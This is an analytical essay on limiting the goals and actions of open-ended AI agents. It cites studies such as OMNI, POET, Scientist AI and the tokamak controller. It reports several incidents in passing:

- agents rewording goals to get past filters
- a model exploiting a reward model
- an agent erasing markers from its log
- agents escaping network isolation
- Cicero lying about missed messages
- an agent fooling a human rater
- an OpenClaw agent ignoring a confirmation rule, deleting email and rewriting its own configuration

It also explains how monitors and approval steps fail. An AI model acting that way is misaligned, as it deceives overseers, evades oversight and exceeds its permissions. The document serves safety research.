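The filter becomes much less reliable if the system searches for ways past it. Suppose an agent rewords a harmful goal whenever the filter rejects it, and each wording has an independent 1 percent chance of passing. The goal then has a 63 percent chance of passing within 100 attempts. An agent that learned from its rejections would probably need fewer attempts.

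A system can get past a filter without any intention to deceive, as happened in ACES, whose labeler accepted misleading comments. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar result at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team trained a language model to write text that another model would rate as positive. For every prompt the team tested, the trained model steered the text towards a wedding party. Christiano suggested that the rating model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The rating model might have rated ordinary stories reasonably well, but training had produced a model that exploited its preference for weddings.

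### Interestingness as a filter

Designers can also filter goals to stop an agent from wasting time. An agent that practices only tasks it is getting better at may still work indefinitely on trivial variations, such as rearranging silverware. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to steer agents towards tasks that people would find interesting.

OMNI gives each task a weight based on how much the agent's success rate has recently changed. It then tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well, and the model predicts which of the others are interesting. OMNI multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001 and picks tasks at random, with probability proportional to their weights.

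Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They used 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that repeated these with different numbers (such as collecting several pieces of wood), and 1,023 that they treated as impossible for the agent. They also used BabyAI, a small grid world where an agent follows instructions such as going to a ball and then opening a door. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time.

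| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | BabyAI, all tasks (of 1,364) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 |
| By learning progress and interestingness | 14 | 82 | 8 |

The filter helped the agent learn more tasks of both kinds in Crafter, including the boring ones it discouraged, probably because the advanced tasks require an agent to collect the same materials many times. Narrowing the choice of goals can therefore make an agent more capable. However, Zhang and colleagues themselves decided what counted as boring in these two worlds, and the language model only had to match their choices.

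GPT-4 also invented tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen, without a fixed list. It wrote each task in ordinary language and as code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. When the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not yet pick up the apple, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato. An agent trained on such suggestions learned more tasks than one trained on randomly generated tasks.

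A designer can read this code to see exactly what counts as success, which was impossible with the language model's judgments in LMA3. But the code for slicing a potato checks only a few things, such as whether the potato ends up sliced, so an agent that also smashed every plate in the kitchen would still pass.

These experiments measured how many skills the agents learned, not how safe they were. A harmful goal can also be interesting, as a new toxin would be to a chemist. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that a model of interestingness may not match human values. To filter out harmful goals, designers would have to ask the model about harm, then test it on a mixture of harmful and harmless goals.

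Filters on a system's goals would also need to block harmful goals completely. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 equally weighted tasks, one of them harmful, and a filter multiplies the harmful task's weight by 0.001. The agent would then pick that task about once per million choices, and over a million choices it would have a 63 percent chance of picking it at least once. A small weight is suitable for a boring task because the task may turn out to be useful.

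### Stepping stones and the need for new goals

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman doubt that anyone can tell in advance which goals will be useful. According to Dharna and colleagues' summary of their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they argue that objectives mislead a search when the task is hard enough, because the stepping stones to success are rarely intuitive and a fixed measure of progress tends to miss them. A system that had to justify every goal by its expected benefit would therefore give up on many of these stepping stones.

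POET offers some support. It trains simulated agents on obstacle courses that gradually change, and sometimes moves an agent from one course to another. Hughes and colleagues report that agents eventually solved courses that direct optimization could not.

The argument against rewarding only visible progress towards a target doesn't apply to every limit on a system's goals. POET has no final target, but its designers fixed the range of possible terrain. A designer could likewise exclude harmful goals and still allow goals with no obvious use. Excluding harmful goals would be harder in a field such as virology, where the same experiment may be a step towards a vaccine or a weapon.

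Hughes and colleagues object to fixed limits for another reason: a system eventually runs out of new things to do. The agent AdA, trained in XLand2, gained new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off. POET would also stop producing anything new once its agents could handle every possible terrain. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an AI able to outperform people at a wide range of tasks would have to be open-ended, and that training on a fixed set of data is unlikely to produce one.

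Even if Hughes and colleagues are right, their argument shows only that developers with that ambition need open-ended systems, and many useful systems are much narrower. AlphaGo was open-ended for a human observer by their own definition, although the rules of Go fixed its goal and its legal moves. They reply that self-play of this kind cannot by itself produce discoveries that combine ideas from different fields. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective without making it less open-ended. In their view, developers should not try to build powerful systems with such problems.

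### Control and creativity

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) illustrates the conflict with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and what they may share. The second society would probably make much slower progress, but scientists in the first might publish better methods for making biological weapons.

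Ecoffet and colleagues think that designers have less control over an open-ended search than over ordinary optimization. A researcher who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but one running an open-ended search rewards something like novelty or survival and hopes that useful results will follow. They compare guiding such a search to regulating an economy, since a small change to the rules may have large, unexpected effects.

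Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest that it may be desirable for agents to abandon what the search rewarded. Evolution favored reproduction, but people have used reason to question their desires and pursue things such as justice and art. The researchers argue that a society devoted entirely to reproduction would have eliminated much of what people value.

However, people judge this outcome by human values. If evolution had been a designer who wanted only reproduction, it would have considered birth control a failure. An AI that abandoned its designers' goals in the same way might adopt goals they did not approve of. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that even a superintelligent system could pursue something trivial, such as making paperclips.

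Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations because their evidence on whether control is possible is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that later selection can shape what an open-ended process has produced. But the cane toads that people released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

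### Safety checks on a system that keeps changing

Sheth and colleagues are more concerned about when designers check a system. They define the estimated risk of an output a at time t as

R_t(a) = E[h(a) | M_t],

where h(a) is the harm it would do and M_t is what an observer has learned by then. An output is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no more than a threshold ε. A safety check fails over time if one output is below the threshold but a later one is above it. An open-ended system keeps producing outputs that are harder to predict, so a designer who has approved the early ones knows little about what comes later.

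Unpredictable outputs need not be harmful. A program that could only write sheet music might surprise musicians forever without exceeding the threshold. The formula describes how a check could fail but doesn't prove that it will. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a similar condition on alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Learnability also means that an observer who keeps watching will get better at predicting the system. Their argument is therefore a good reason to repeat safety checks, but a weaker reason to think that checks cannot work.

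One suggestion is to let a system explore only within a small distance of behavior already known to be safe. Designers would have to decide where to measure that distance from. If the system may move 0.01 units from the last approved behavior at each step, it can travel 10 units in 1,000 steps, although each step looks minor. Measuring from the original behavior prevents this drift but also prevents the system from discovering anything far from that behavior.

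Sheth and colleagues do not want to restrict all open-ended research. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics or medicine, where a failure could be severe or irreversible. How much to restrict a system would therefore depend on what it can affect as well as on how novel its goals are.

### An AI that pursues no goals

Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding the problem of choosing safe goals by building an AI that does not pursue any. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. If a doctor asked how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, the system would estimate a probability but would not run a trial or try to influence the result.

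A system that only answered questions would have no reason to seek power as a means to something else. Its answers might still affect the world, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking it about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no influence. They also want to train it towards an objective that does not depend on interacting with the real world.

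A harder problem is that companies may build agents anyway, because agents can complete work that a question-answering system can only advise on. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for these agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

An agent might search for harmful actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, just as it might search for wordings that pass a goal filter. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become more accurate with more computing power, which would make such errors rarer. But they are proposing a research plan, so others have no finished system to test against agents that search for these errors.

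### Krenn's program and the tokamak controller

Krenn's quantum-optics program worked within narrow limits and still surprised him. It assembled virtual experiments from components available in his laboratory, such as lasers, beam splitters and crystals, and calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce. If all the photons were maximally entangled, it reported the result. The program also added useful arrangements to its toolbox as ready-made units, all built from the original components.

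After several days of discussion with his advisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realized that the program had reached ten dimensions instead of nine by rediscovering a technique from a famous experiment in the early 1990s. He had not known about the technique, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement.

The program made this discovery with a fixed success test and a limited set of components, but these limits did not let Krenn predict it. He knew everything the program could use and was still wrong about what it could achieve. His mistake was harmless because the program could only propose designs, which physicists could check before building anything. Bengio and colleagues want to use AI for science in much the same way.

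However, the program could not follow up its own result. Krenn's group noticed that the numbers of ways to combine one, two, three and four photon-pair sources were 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked up these numbers in an online encyclopedia and found the same sequence in graph theory, which studies networks of points and links. This connection let them translate questions about quantum experiments into graph theory, answer them there and translate the answers back. Hughes and colleagues could fairly point out that the physicists made this discovery because they were free to pursue a new question.

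The tokamak controller also had a single, acceptable goal: keeping the plasma stable. For two seconds, it did as well as the controllers that physicists had spent years perfecting. But it used coils that strained the machine. Human engineers would have avoided them, but the controller had no information about strain.

Inspecting the goal could not have revealed this problem. In the earlier notation, the goal g was acceptable, but B(g) included a behavior outside A. Taking the coils out of the controller's reach removed that behavior without changing the goal. This is good evidence that limiting actions can work when limiting goals would not.

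The repair was simple because the controller did not need those coils. If it had, the researchers might have added a penalty for strain, and would then have needed to measure strain accurately so that the controller could not exploit errors in the measurement. The physicists already knew the coils had a different purpose, and might have anticipated the problem if someone had asked them to review the available controls as well as the goal.

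### Which limits would have helped

The table gives a judgment of which limits would probably have prevented five of the incidents.

| Incident | Limit on goals | Limit on actions or resources | Better evaluator | Human approval of new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tokamak controller strained the machine | No | Yes | Yes, if it measured strain | No |
| Motif's agent faked a visit to the oracle | No | Unlikely | Yes | No |
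| The AI Scientist filled nearly a terabyte of storage | No | Yes | No | No |
| A Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed the markers from its log | No | Yes, if it could not edit the log | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | No | Yes, if the isolation had held | Perhaps | Only if it covered intermediate goals |

People assigned the goals in all of these cases, so a limit on goals would not have helped. This makes the cases a slightly unfair test of such limits, which matter more for systems that can choose their own projects. For example, a system that ran a chemistry laboratory and chose what to make would be safer if its designers had ruled out nerve agents. But few documented incidents involve systems with that much freedom, so there is little evidence about how well such limits would work.

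Designers can limit a system's actions without foreseeing why it might do something harmful. A storage quota stops a program from filling a disk whether the program is hoarding resources or has made a mistake. Bengio and colleagues also suggest restricting an agent to one field of knowledge and a short planning horizon. These limits can make a system less useful, and a limit fails if the system finds a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did with their network isolation.

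A better evaluator helps when the fault is in the score, but only for the behavior it examines. Dharna and colleagues describe Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation board game Diplomacy. Its designers tried to keep its messages consistent with its plans. When an honest reply would have revealed that Cicero was about to betray an ally, it sometimes sent no reply. It later apologized and falsely claimed to have missed the ally's messages. Checking a program's messages does not prevent it from misleading someone by staying silent.

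A person who spent 30 seconds approving each of 100,000 goals would need about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks. Sheth and colleagues suggest having a monitor that is cheap to run screen every goal and refer the worrying ones to a more capable supervisor. Suppose the monitor is the filter from the earlier example, which catches 99 of the 100 harmful goals, and it also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. The supervisor then has to review about 5,100 goals, which takes 42 hours. Because only 2 percent of these are harmful, the supervisor may get used to approving whatever the monitor refers. The supervisor also never sees the harmful goal that the monitor missed.

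People can also misjudge what they see. In another of Dharna and colleagues' cases, a person judged an agent learning to manipulate objects with a claw. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be handling the object when it wasn't. Approving the goal beforehand would not have prevented this, because handling objects was what the person wanted.

A requirement to ask for approval must also stay in force while the agent works. Sheth and colleagues recount a report in which a user told OpenClaw, an AI agent, to confirm before acting. The agent discarded this instruction when it shortened its working memory, and began deleting the user's email. The user could not stop it remotely. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior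 for two weeks. Software outside the agent could have required confirmation for each deletion and blocked changes to the file.

Researchers have rarely compared these limits in controlled experiments. Ecoffet and colleagues cite work in which human guidance made novelty search more efficient, and suggest studying whether it could also make the results safer. They also propose a benchmark called selective discovery, in which a search would have to find very good examples of listed desirable kinds of result without ever finding good examples of listed undesirable kinds. In a simpler version, it would have to find as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever testing one that made the robot crash into a wall. This is difficult because a search normally has to test a behavior to determine what it does.

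Researchers could compare the limits directly by giving one system a goal filter, another a restricted set of actions and a third both, then counting the harmful results and useful discoveries from each. If restricting actions alone prevented as much harm as both limits together, the goal filter would add no safety and might prevent some useful discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues did not run these tests.
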